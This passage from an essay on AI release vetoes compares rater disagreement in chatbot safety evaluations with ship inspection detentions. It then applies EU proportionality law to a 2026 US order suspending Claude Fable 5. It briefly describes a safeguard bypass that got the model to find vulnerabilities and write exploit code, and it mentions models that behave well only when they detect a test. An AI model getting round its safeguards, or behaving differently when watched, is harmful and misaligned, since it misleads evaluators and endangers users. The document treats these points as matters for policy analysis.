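Some disagreement comes from principle, and hiring more raters won't remove it. If a single rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

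kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If one psychiatrist's ratings have a reliability (*r*) of 0.269, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.525, and the average of nine would have a reliability of about 0.77. Two panels of nine from the same pool would therefore give fairly similar averages. A pool with more psychiatrists who wanted explicit reminders would give equally stable averages, but with lower scores for boundaries.

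None of the six studies asked raters whether a model had crossed a catastrophic-risk threshold, such as OpenAI's High or Critical level. That judgement differs from rating hundreds of short answers because a few reviewers read long reports on one model, often discuss them together, and may never learn whether they were right. Anthropic's experience suggests that the judgement can be very hard, since more than nine months of work didn't settle whether its models had crossed one such threshold.

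A company could start to measure agreement on these thresholds with little effort by asking each reviewer to write down a verdict before the group meets. Collecting enough models to calculate a precise agreement coefficient would take years, but a simple record of split votes would still be useful. For example, the board should know if four of five reviewers privately thought a model was over the threshold and the group then decided it wasn't.

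### What disagreement does to a release rule

A developer that uses a veto needs a rule for split verdicts, and that rule can matter more than the threshold. In the example with rare severe failures, 12 failures would count as severe if either tester could trigger the veto, but only two would if both had to agree. Letting one tester trigger it guards against missed hazards but adds false blocks, much as extra tests do. A developer that chooses the reviewers can also pick lenient ones without changing the policy.

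Developers can make a veto more consistent by separating the facts from the standard. Raters could probably agree almost every time on whether a chatbot told the user that it was an AI. Whether it has to do so is a policy choice, which the developer can settle in writing before testing starts. This makes the verdict predictable, but it applies one school of psychiatry's view to everybody. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may put off people who have no other support, while loose ones may encourage others to rely on a chatbot too much.

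Disagreement between raters also affects people who prefer to weigh all the results, but at an earlier stage. If three raters score an answer 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if all three had given it a 3, which hides the fact that one of them saw a serious problem. The developer can avoid this by reporting the split in the safety case and treating the worst rating as an objection they have to answer.

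Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review. This is sensible if strong disagreement is unusual. But when rating boundaries, two of their psychiatrists gave the same answer a 4 and a 2 in 163 of 360 cases, so a rule that sent every answer with a two-point gap to human review would have sent at least 45% of them. It would be quicker to ask the two psychiatrists why they disagreed, which is how the argument about reminders came to light in the interviews.

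Disagreement between reviewers is less of a problem under a conditional block, because the developer can sometimes satisfy the strictest reviewer without resolving the disagreement. For example, adding a short reminder that the chatbot is an AI would take very little work, and the psychiatrist who thought the answers were already acceptable might not mind.

The psychiatrist who worried about cold answers might object, though, if the reminder made a frightened user close the chat. So reviewers may disagree again when the developer asks to lift the block, this time about whether the repair worked. If new reviewers judge the repair, a lenient panel could pass a chatbot that hasn't improved. The reviewers who imposed the block should therefore rate the old and new answers together, without knowing which are which.

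## How consistent ship detentions are, and how the two compare

Ship inspectors also disagree about which defects are serious, but they have worked with a single-defect rule for more than 40 years, so researchers have had time to study the disagreement. Most defects don't stop a ship. In 2025, inspectors in the Tokyo MoU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris MoU, found defects in 23,230 of 35,546 inspections, according to *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025*. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reports 1,255 detentions. That is 3.5% of all inspections, or about 5% of those that found a defect.

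The Paris MoU detains slightly more. Its rate was 4.25% in 2022, 3.81% in 2023 and 4.03% in 2024, according to the Paris MoU (2025). In 2025 it was 4.18%, or 688 detentions in 16,474 inspections, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance*. The Black Sea had the highest rate, at 6.8%, but many ships there are old freighters and bulk carriers. The Maritime Executive also reports that detentions in the Tokyo MoU have more than doubled since 2021, but 2021 was a pandemic year, and the figures come from Survitec, which specialises in fire and survival equipment. The Tokyo MoU's detention rate fell in 2025.

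Inspectors can be inconsistent even when the average detention rate is steady. A region would have a detention rate of 4% if every inspector detained one ship in 25, or if half of them detained two in 25 and the other half never detained any.

### The country makes a difference

A ship's chance of detention should depend on its condition and voyage, not on which country inspects it. Knapp (2007) tested this in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety* with about 183,000 inspections from several regimes between 1999 and 2004, using regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding others constant. Differences in the chance of detention came mainly from the country of inspection and how its inspectors treated the defects they found, and not necessarily from the ship's age, size, flag, class or owner. Most of these factors still help inspectors choose which ships to board.

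Her data covered regimes with different procedures and resources, so some variation is unsurprising. EU countries provide a stricter test of consistency, because a directive binds them to the same detention criteria. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) covers 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015 in 25 countries, identified only by number. On average, 3.4% of inspections led to detention. The rate was 11.8% in the country labelled MS4, while MS6 and MS12 detained no ships.

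Part of that gap comes from differences in the ships inspected. Inspectors detained 0.9% of the newest ships and 8.5% of those over 30 years old. They detained 2.7% of ships from the flags with the best records and 15.7% from the flags with the worst. Graziano and colleagues therefore compared the countries again, allowing for the type of inspection and the ship's type, age and flag. MS4 was still 6.1 percentage points more likely to detain a ship than MS1, their baseline country, and MS2 was 4.8 points less likely. That leaves the strictest and most lenient countries almost 11 points apart.

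The regression treats ships that match on paper as the same, even though one 20-year-old bulk carrier may be spotless and another falling apart. If MS4 lies on a route that attracts badly run ships, it may be right to detain more of them. Ship characteristics also explained more than the country of inspection did. Country alone explained only 6.5% of the variation in whether inspectors found any defect, and adding the ship's characteristics raised this to 22%. The remaining 78% includes the effects of the ship's actual condition, the inspector and luck.

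The countries also differed on two separate judgements, whether a ship has a defect and whether the defect is serious enough for detention. Inspectors in MS2 recorded 3.5 defects per inspection, one of the highest figures, yet MS2 came out as the least likely to detain a comparable ship. Inspectors in MS11 recorded only 1.4 but detained 6.7% of ships (about nine, as MS11 made just 138 inspections). Two AI testing teams might likewise find the same failures in a chatbot and still give opposite verdicts on its release.

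### Ports, and what people in shipping think of them

Ports within one country seem to differ too. *Identifying stakeholder perceptions and realities of Paris MoU inspections* (Piniella, Alcaide and Rodríguez-Díaz, 2020) compares Spanish ports using figures from 2014. Algeciras received almost 27,000 ships and detained 13. Barcelona and Valencia each received between 7,000 and 8,000; Barcelona detained three and Valencia one. That is 4.9 detentions per 10,000 arrivals in Algeciras, 3.9 in Barcelona and 1.4 in Valencia.

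These ratios are weak evidence of leniency because they divide detentions by traffic rather than by inspections. Valencia's inspectors might be lenient, or they might board fewer ships, or the ships that call there might be in better condition. Valencia also had only one detention, so a second would have doubled its ratio.

Piniella and colleagues also surveyed 343 people in shipping, recruited through LinkedIn. Of these, 76% thought inspections were not equally strict across the Paris MoU, and 58% saw differences between ports in the same country. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But 71% of the 55 inspectors who responded also saw differences between countries, and inspectors have little reason to exaggerate their own profession's inconsistency.

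Interviews with 14 senior figures in *After 40 years of regional and coordinated ship safety inspections* (Graziano, Schröder-Hinrichs and Olçer, 2017) suggest one explanation. Several said that southern European countries detain ships more readily. A shipowners' representative said, "In the North, you can in more cases talk your way out of it." Northern inspectors are more often former seafarers, who tend to ask whether the ship is safe to sail, while southern inspectors more often lack that experience and follow the written procedure. People from the industry preferred the northern approach, and policymakers preferred the southern one. As with the psychiatrists who disagreed about what a chatbot should say about itself, the two groups want different things from an inspection.

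### Who comes aboard

Each country decides how many inspectors to send. In the EU data, 57% of inspections had only one inspector. Lone inspectors detained 1.7% of ships, pairs 4.3%, and teams of three or more 13.8%. These gaps didn't shrink after allowing for the ship and the country. Pairs were then 3.8 percentage points more likely than lone inspectors to detain a ship, and larger teams were 14 points more likely.

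The obvious explanation is that a team finds more problems. A lone inspector with 40 minutes might spend 20 on the bridge and lifeboats and 20 on everything else, while three inspectors could each spend the full 40 on one or two areas. Or a manager may send three inspectors because the ship is already expected to be in bad condition. Team size also can't explain all the differences between countries, since MS2 sent more than two inspectors on average to ordinary inspections.

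Graziano and colleagues propose a cheap way to test whether team size affects detentions. A port authority would randomly assign one, two or three inspectors to each ship due for inspection. If larger teams still detained more ships, team size would be the cause. An AI developer could similarly assign test transcripts at random to one reviewer or a panel to learn how much its block rate depends on the number of reviewers.

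An inspector's profession seems to matter less than team size. Spain accredits ship's captains, chief engineers, naval architects and radio officers as inspectors. In *Evaluating the impact of PSC inspectors' professional profile*, Ravira and Piniella (2016) studied 387 inspections from 2011 by 15 Spanish inspectors. Lone chief engineers found many faults in propulsion, while captains found more in lifesaving equipment and living conditions. Pairs of a chief engineer and a naval architect made the most detentions, followed by chief engineers working alone.

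It is plausible that people find faults where they know how to look. The result for detentions is less certain, because only 27 detentions were divided among several kinds of team, and a few difficult ships could have changed the order of the teams. The study by Piniella and colleagues reuses these 387 inspections, so it adds no separate evidence on this point.

The EU data cover 845 inspectors and show a smaller effect. Inspections involving former engine-room officers were 0.5 percentage points more likely to lead to detention than those involving former deck officers, and inspections involving architects and engineers were 1 point more likely. Graziano and colleagues call the effects of background very small. But only 3.8% of deck officers' inspections led to detention, so one extra point is an increase of about a quarter.

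Better training might reduce some of these differences. An official from the EU's maritime safety agency said in the interviews that some countries give inspectors training close to a university degree, while others leave new recruits on their own from the first day. Spain's training requirements are fairly demanding. New inspectors complete between 15 and 25 supervised inspections, several courses and a week-long seminar in Lisbon, and they must renew their accreditation every five years. Even so, Ravira and Piniella found that some Spanish harbour offices detained ships for defects that most offices didn't consider serious enough for detention.

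### The same ship a few weeks later

Fieldwork can follow individual ships and inspectors, which national statistics can't. For *Problems of global governance*, Bloor (2003) accompanied 12 British inspectors on 33 inspections over seven months. At one office, an inspector recorded an average of 1.4 defects per inspection over a year, while a colleague recorded 8.4. The colleague may have boarded worse ships, but inspectors' habits also differed. Only one of the inspectors Bloor followed routinely checked the temperature of the meat store, and only one checked that the ship's bell was in place.

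Some ships' histories are more alarming. Ten inspections of the *Agios Athanasius*, a 23-year-old bulk carrier, had recorded only one defect in total. A British inspector then found 23 defects and detained the ship. Another ship had 22 defects, including faults in both lifeboats, though its previous British inspection had found none. A third had broken down and drifted off the French coast two months after a clean inspection in Spain. An inspector then found 14 defects but let it go because it was due in dry dock within two weeks.

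Ships deteriorate between inspections, and an inspector who has just heard from the coastguard will look harder than one on a routine visit, so these successive judgements were not independent. None of the studies described here had two inspectors judge the same ship separately at the same time.

Such a study would be fairly simple to run. Two inspectors would board a ship on the same morning, work separately and write down their verdicts before comparing notes. A cheaper version could use the pictures of defects that the Tokyo MOU already publishes on its website. Researchers could show the same 200 pictures to inspectors from several countries and calculate how well they agree. This would test only how inspectors judge the hazard, because somebody has already found the defect in each picture.

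Bloor also saw how a crew's behaviour can affect an inspector's judgement. On one ship, the chief engineer refused to accept that an exhaust leak beside the emergency generator was a hazard, and the mate joked about the inspector's request for safer steps. The inspector was inclined to detain the ship, which had two or so borderline defects, but his manager advised against it. He listed 11 defects instead, knowing the long list would bring the ship more inspections. Rudeness isn't a detainable deficiency, but the crew's attitude was relevant because officers who don't take safety seriously may handle an emergency badly. A reviewer of an AI system could find it just as hard to separate a developer's attitude from the danger of its product.

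### Do detentions predict accidents?

If inspectors disagree, accident records could in principle show who was right. Knapp combined her inspection data with records of about 11,000 ship accidents, which the industry calls casualties. She found that inspections had a measurable effect on the probability of very serious casualties, but not on that of serious or less serious ones. This is encouraging, since the system mainly exists to prevent the worst accidents. But most inspections end without a detention, so the finding doesn't show that inspectors detain the right ships. Her data also predate the inspection scheme Europe introduced in 2011.

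Later evidence points the same way but does not settle the matter. Ravira and Piniella cite a 2008 study by Li and Zheng, which concluded that enforcement by port states improves ship safety. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* quotes the Tokyo MoU's view that a falling casualty rate, and its strong correlation with the detention rate, proves that the system works. However, any two figures that fall over the same years will correlate. Better-built ships would have fewer accidents and fewer detentions even if inspections achieved nothing.

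Age is the strongest single predictor of a ship's detention, but it may not predict accidents. The Maritime Executive, citing the insurer Allianz, reports that half of the incidents in 2024 involved ships at least 20 years old. According to the same article, 44% of the world's ships are at least 25 years old. If both figures cover similar fleets, older ships may have had no more than their share of incidents.

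When inspectors detain a dangerous ship and the owner repairs it, the ship becomes less likely to sink. If it then has no accident, a correct detention can look unnecessary.

Because some ports are stricter than others, researchers could test whether detention prevents accidents. They could compare similar ships with similar defects, some detained by strict ports and others allowed to sail by lenient ones. If the ships that sailed had more accidents over the next year, the strict ports were probably right to detain. If 1% of the ships that sailed had a serious accident and detention halved the risk, researchers would need about 4,700 ships in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the current rate, ports in the Paris MoU would take nearly seven years to detain that many ships.

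### Why nobody can say which judgements are more consistent

The available figures can't show whether ship inspectors agree with each other more than people who rate AI failures do, because the two sets of studies measure different things. Most of the AI studies had several raters judge the same items and calculated agreement coefficients, which ranged from poor to almost perfect. The ship studies mostly compare detention rates between inspectors or countries that inspected different ships.

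Two inspectors can have the same detention rate and never detain the same ship. If each detains 40 of the same 1,000 ships, with no overlap, both have a rate of 4% and they agree on 92% of the ships, but their kappa is about −0.04.

Different detention rates are more informative because they limit how well two inspectors could agree. If one detained 12% of a group of ships and the other 1%, their kappa couldn't exceed 0.14, even if the stricter inspector detained every ship that the lenient one did. That 11-point gap is about the same as the one between the strictest and most lenient EU countries. With rates of 5% and 3%, kappa could be as high as 0.74. The EU figures suggest that inspectors from the two extremes would agree badly, if the gap reflects their strictness rather than hidden differences between the ships. The figures don't set such a low limit for inspectors from more typical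 countries.

### Ships and AI, point by point

The conditions under which people make these judgements are easier to compare.

| | Ships | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Published defect lists | Guidelines give examples of detainable deficiencies, with standard codes | Companies publish risk thresholds, but often not the test result that would block a release |
| Physical observability | Inspectors can see a cracked window or try to start a generator | Logs record what an agent did, but tests only sample what a model might do |
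| Inspector training | The EU sets minimum qualifications, and each country runs its own training | Studies train their own raters, in one case for 90 minutes |
| Repeat inspections | Ships meet new inspectors, often in another country | Outsiders repeat some tests, often with limited access |
| Appeal | The owner can appeal, but the ship stays in port meanwhile | The developer's own leadership usually has the final say |
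| Accident records | Researchers have matched thousands of casualties with inspection records | Researchers collect public incidents, but can seldom link them to a test before release |

Ship detention has the advantage in every row of the table, but the advantage is smaller than it looks because the defect lists still leave most decisions to the inspector, as the Spanish harbour offices show. Bloor also doubts that stricter checklists would solve the problem, since people have to interpret them too.

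Some hazards on ships are also hard to observe. Exhausted crews cause accidents, but inspectors can't watch a ship at sea, so they check its records of working hours. Bloor found that people in the industry widely recognised these records as false. On one ship, the captain admitted that he and the mate worked more than the legal maximum and under-reported their hours. On another, the inspector knew that the recorded hours were wrong but couldn't act without documents to prove it. An AI reviewer who relies on the developer's records has the same problem, and so does one who tests a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

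The last row matters most for improving judgements, because inspectors who agree can still be wrong. Shipping has accident records but has made only limited use of them to check individual detentions. AI developers could start by keeping reviewers' original verdicts for each released system and comparing them with the incidents that follow. A failure that reviewers called minor but later hurt people would show where their threshold was too high.

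### Running a strict rule on uneven judgement

Ship inspection shows that a single-defect rule can operate even when inspectors apply it unevenly. The Paris MoU countries detain nearly 700 ships a year. Bloor argues that inspectors need to catch a substandard ship only occasionally. Neglecting the ship becomes unprofitable if the repairs, port fees, lost income and damaged reputation add up to more than the owner saves.

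Repeat inspections make this possible. Suppose an inspector has only a 30% chance of recognising a certain dangerous ship. At one inspection every six months, the minimum for a high-risk ship, it would meet six inspectors in three years. If their judgements were independent, the chance that at least one of them caught it would be

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁶ ≈ 0.88.

But a lenient inspection can also delay the next one. Clean reports help a ship qualify as low-risk, and if it is then inspected only once in three years, the chance of catching it drops to 30%. That seems to have happened to the *Agios Athanasius*, whose good record kept it low on the list of ships to inspect. Inspectors' errors aren't independent either. Most of the ship's earlier inspections took place in Spain or in the Greek port of Piraeus, so inspectors with similar habits may have repeated the same mistake.

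Uneven judgements about one ship also affect others under the same flag. The Paris MoU (2026) grades flags by their ships' inspections and detentions over three years, and a flag's grade counts towards the risk score of every ship that flies it. A flag whose ships often visit strict ports could therefore get a worse grade than it deserves.

Owners bear some of the cost of inconsistent detentions. In Spain in 2014, detained ships stayed in port for almost ten days on average, according to Piniella and colleagues. At The Maritime Executive's low-end charter rates of $10,000 to $18,000 a day, each detention would cost roughly $100,000 to $180,000 in lost income alone. The owner of an equally bad ship in a lenient port would lose nothing. Some operators respond by choosing ports with weaker enforcement, a practice known as port shopping. An AI developer that picks its own evaluators can similarly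 choose lenient ones, without having to move its system.

Crews suffer the most when inspectors miss a dangerous ship. When British inspectors detained the *Panagia Odigitria* in 2002, they found 42 defects, too little food for the next leg of the voyage and sailors who hadn't been paid for almost four months. The detaining inspector told Bloor that he visited the ship only because a pilot had complained about it, as he still had paperwork from an earlier detention. Inspectors at the time also had a quota to meet, and the worst ships took the longest, so Bloor thought the system rewarded inspectors for choosing the second-worst ship in port.

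AI releases offer fewer chances than shipping does to correct a bad judgement. If one inspector wrongly clears a ship, another may stop it at the next port. A model that passes its review can reach millions of people within days, and the developer can't recall published weights. Developers who want to tolerate inconsistent reviewers therefore need to add a second check. They could release a system to a small group first, then have a different team test it, without seeing the first team's verdict, before making it available to everyone.

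## When holding a system back is proportionate

Releasing a system to a small group first gives a second team a chance to catch what the first one missed, but it keeps everyone else waiting. When a public authority decides whether the wait is worth it, EU law requires the decision to be proportionate. Lenaerts (2021), the president of the EU's Court of Justice, explains in *Proportionality as a matrix principle promoting the effectiveness of EU law* that an authority must not go further than its aim in the public interest requires.

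The Court gave a fuller version in 1990, in a case about a ban on certain hormones for farm animals. According to a summary of the judgment by CVCE, an online archive on European integration, a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several measures would work, the authority must choose the least onerous one, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. The legal scholar Pirker calls this the classic four-step structure.

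The test also applies to measures other than bans. The Court had used almost the same words a year earlier about charges on companies, according to Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality*. An order to add a monitor to an AI system would therefore have to pass the test too.

### One failure, four steps

Suppose an authority wants to keep the health chatbot described earlier off the market because it gives dangerously wrong answers to 2% of questions about doses.

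The authority needs a legitimate aim. Protecting patients from overdoses clearly qualifies, but protecting a local company from a foreign rival wouldn't. This requirement is easy to meet, but it determines what the authority can argue later. If the aim is to prevent overdoses, the authority can't defend the order by showing that the chatbot is rude.

The block must also be suitable, meaning it helps achieve the aim, though it doesn't have to be the best possible measure. Keeping the chatbot off the market stops its wrong answers, so the block easily meets this requirement too. The requirement would be harder to meet for a model that helps attackers if they could get the same help from another model the same day.

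The necessity step usually matters most, because there is nearly always a milder option than a complete block. The table uses the chatbot's earlier figures of ten million conversations a year, 10,000 of which include a question about doses.

| Measure | Dangerous answers that slip through in a year | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Nothing |
| Only clinicians get access, and they notice nine errors in ten | 20 | Everyone else loses the chatbot |
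| A monitor stops 95% of dangerous answers | 10 | A few good answers that the monitor stops by mistake |
| The chatbot refuses dose questions and recognises 99% of them | 2 | Almost 10,000 answers about doses |
| The authority blocks the chatbot | 0 | All ten million conversations |

Restricting the chatbot to clinicians does worse than the monitor on both counts, even if clinicians ask all 10,000 questions. Limited access works better against misuse, as with GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity features. Disabling a feature works well when the hazard is confined to one kind of task, as it is here. Closer monitoring works when someone can catch the mistake before it does harm.

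Which measure is necessary depends on how much risk the authority will accept, because a milder measure can replace a harsher one only if it achieves the aim equally well. If the authority accepts ten dangerous answers a year, it can require no more than the monitor. If it accepts only two, it can require the chatbot to refuse dose questions. If it accepts none, only the full block is enough. An authority could therefore always pass the necessity step by demanding zero risk. One way to test that demand is to ask whether the authority makes it of anything else, such as pharmacies, which also give out a wrong dose now and then.

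The monitor's 95% also has to hold for this chatbot's own mistakes. Fully blocking release for the two weeks needed to test that could be necessary even if a six-month block wouldn't be.

The last step is to weigh what the measure achieves against its disadvantages. The Court often skips this step unless somebody raises it, and the test isn't very demanding. Wolters Kluwer's *Proportionality stricto sensu and the need for an autonomous EU rule-of-law review* quotes the Court as asking whether the disadvantages for some companies are "wholly disproportionate" to the advantages. The break-even rule for holding a system back is stricter, since it would reject a block whose disadvantages even slightly outweighed its benefits.

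Courts also tend to review member states' acts more strictly than the EU's own. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), they usually ask only whether an EU act is manifestly disproportionate, but for a member state's act they ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. If judges follow that pattern for AI, they could uphold an EU decision to block a system's release but strike down the same decision by a national authority.

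### A state's ban and a developer's choice

A developer has no legal duty to be proportionate when it decides not to release its own model. It can hold the model back because of one bad test, a tester's hunch or a change of business plan, much as a publisher can turn down a novel. Customers who have already paid for access may have rights under their contracts, but that is a separate issue. People can easily confuse a developer's decision with one made by a body that does have a duty to be proportionate, because both draw complaints that they "go too far".

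Users can still have a moral complaint. Someone whose rare disease the model might have helped diagnose has a much stronger complaint than someone who wanted better birthday poems. The complaint is weaker if a similar model is available elsewhere, and stronger if people have already built their work around the one they are losing. But people a dangerous model would hurt also have a complaint, and many of them never chose to use it. A considerate developer would look for a milder measure than holding the model back, for the same reasons an authority would, though no court will make it do so.

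The distinction is less clear when officials informally pressure a company. If a minister calls a chief executive and suggests a delay, the company seems to be choosing freely, and it gets none of the protections that come with a formal order. The EU has a formal procedure for something similar. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), the European Commission's AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer. If the developer then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding through a formal decision, which a court can review.

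### What EU authorities can do

The same article gives the Commission its strongest power over general-purpose models. The Commission can "request" that a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it "where necessary and appropriate", and it can fine a developer that ignores the request.

Under the article, the Commission can request safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the clause on restriction and withdrawal, which are harsher measures, doesn't repeat this condition. Proportionality presumably makes up for the omission, because the Commission would struggle to show that a withdrawal was necessary if it hadn't considered safeguards.

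National authorities deal with AI systems that present a risk, including those in high-risk uses such as recruitment. Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven, explains that member states can't restrict AI unless the AI Act authorises it, so authorities can't invent their own bans. Under the usual procedure in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79*, the authority evaluates the system and, if it breaks the rules, gives the company up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. Other countries and the Commission then usually have three months to object.

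AI Act Service Desk's *Article 82* covers a case closer to a single severe failure, in which a high-risk system meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers people. The national authority must then require the company to remove the risk. Supporters of a veto would agree that compliance elsewhere doesn't excuse a hazard. But this block is conditional, because the company must remove the risk rather than abandon the product, and the Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified.

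*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Market Surveillance Regulation, sets the general rules on unsafe products. Authorities must use their powers proportionately, taking account of the actual or potential harm. They can require a repair, a warning, conditions on sale, withdrawal or destruction, but they can require warnings and conditions only if the risk is limited to certain circumstances or users. A warning might be enough for a chatbot that gives bad advice only to people with kidney disease, but not for one that endangers anyone who asks about a dose.

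When a product poses a serious risk, the authority must ensure it is withdrawn or recalled if no other effective means would eliminate the risk, or else prohibit its sale. It must decide whether the risk is serious based on the nature of the hazard and how likely it is. A safer rival isn't enough to make a product a serious risk, so an AI model can't fail this test just because a competitor's model refuses more jailbreaks.

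Companies also have procedural rights. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. Before deciding, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act at once, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the decision promptly. Developers of general-purpose models have the same rights, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

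A hearing is more useful if the authority can check what the company tells it. The law firm CMS describes draft rules that would let the Commission demand access to a model's source code and weights for its evaluations. With that access, the Commission could test a proposed safeguard before deciding that only a withdrawal would work.

The EU's import rules show how a block can expire automatically. In the version published by EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, customs officers must hold a product at the border if they have reason to believe that it presents a serious risk. If the product authority doesn't ask them within four working days to keep holding it, they must release it, provided everything else is in order. A busy authority could miss the deadline, so under the regulation, releasing a product doesn't count as proof that it complies.

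### When a detention is undue

Shipping law goes further in protecting owners. The European Union's ship inspection directive requires "all possible efforts" to avoid an undue detention or delay, and IMO guidance uses almost the same words. An owner whose ship is unduly detained or delayed can claim compensation for any resulting loss or damage.

A detention can turn out to be unnecessary without being undue. Suppose an inspector detains a ship because the crew can't start the emergency generator, and an hour later they find a switch in the wrong position. She was probably right to detain it on what she knew. If she then kept it in port for three more days because she hadn't done the paperwork, the owner would have a much stronger claim that the detention was undue. Similarly, under the law of the sea, a country that detains an unseaworthy ship because it threatens to pollute must let it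 continue "immediately" once the cause is removed.

The evidence an owner needs also depends on the problem. For bad living and working conditions on board, the authority can accept a plan to fix them if it is satisfied that the owner will carry it out quickly. A plan to repair a hole in the hull during the voyage would be less reassuring. Similarly, an AI developer's promise to fix a problem after release is acceptable only when little can go wrong in the meantime.

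Compensation gives authorities a reason to be careful, but it could also make them timid. If one block in ten is undue and each undue block costs the owner $50 million, an authority that always compensated owners for undue blocks would expect to pay $5 million per block. It would pay nothing for disasters that followed from its failures to act, so it might let dangerous products through to protect its budget. Putting the burden of proof on the owner reduces this problem. If only one in five unduly blocked owners could prove their case, the expected payment would fall to $1 million per block, but the other four would bear losses that weren't their fault.

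The Market Surveillance Regulation's rules on corrective measures include no similar right to compensation, although national law may offer one. Countries may let their authorities reclaim the full cost of their work, including testing, from a company whose product breaks the rules.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government came close to applying a one-failure veto to a model already on the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real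 time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The legal tool was an export control. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in the use of such controls on advanced AI.

Most of what is known about why the government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the reason look weak. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government may have had other reasons that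 it didn't share.

The model went offline despite several favourable results. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also pointed to thousands of hours of earlier testing, some by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

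The block ended in stages, after what CyberScoop describes as weeks of negotiation with the White House and the Commerce Department. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

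US authorities don't have to apply the EU's test, but its steps are useful for judging the order. National security is a legitimate aim. The order was less obviously suitable, because an American attacker could have used the same trick and a foreign one could have used another model. The order looks weakest on necessity. The eventual remedy was a filter that sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all requests about software vulnerabilities there for two weeks and left the rest of Fable 5 running.

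In the government's defence, nobody could have been sure on 12 June how broad the bypass was. A narrow bypass can be the first sign of a much broader one, so a few days offline to find out would be easy to justify. Whether 18 days were necessary depends on when the testers established that the problem was small, and Anthropic's account doesn't include that date.

The procedure is harder to defend. Under the EU's product rules, an authority can act urgently without hearing the company first, but it must still state its exact grounds. If Anthropic's description of the letter is accurate, the letter would not have met that requirement. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

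The company also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because it suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. This argument is convenient for a developer, but the problem with vetoes is real. If every model fails a test, a veto based on that test blocks them all, so the rule has to distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

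Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. The first criterion is also a good test of suitability, since blocking a model achieves little if the jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools.

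### What the suspension cost

Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but neither of its posts quantifies what was lost when it became unavailable. The loss was certainly smaller than the model's full value, because Anthropic's other models kept working. New sessions moved to Opus 4.8 or whichever model the user had chosen, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, so some people will have lost work. Customers in the UK had no say in the American decision, but the report cites a British minister who pointed out that the pause had affected them.

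Anthropic's security partners also lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to defend against cyberattacks. That may have increased the danger that the government was worried about.

The filter also disrupts harmless use. If it wrongly blocks an extra 5% of requests and people use the model at a steady rate, it will block as many harmless requests in 360 days as an 18-day shutdown would. At 0.5%, that would take almost ten years. Anthropic has reported in its account that wrongful blocks increased, but not by how much, and it plans to reduce them. Users whose requests are blocked still get an answer from Opus 4.8. The filter was probably much less disruptive than a shutdown, but outsiders can't tell how much less without the real rate.

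### Precaution and what nobody can undo

The precautionary principle allows an authority to act against a serious threat before it has proof. EU law recognises it alongside proportionality, but the two lead to different answers when the evidence is unclear. People who stress precaution argue that proof of a catastrophe may come only when it happens. Those who stress proportionality reply that tests can never rule out every danger, so an authority that waits to be certain a system is safe would never allow its release.

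Much of this dispute is about who has to prove what. Under a conditional block, the developer already has to show that the block can end. The authority could be required to have substantiated concern, but not proof, before it starts a block, and then to review the block on fixed dates and show each time that nothing milder would work. Each side would then have a burden it can realistically meet.

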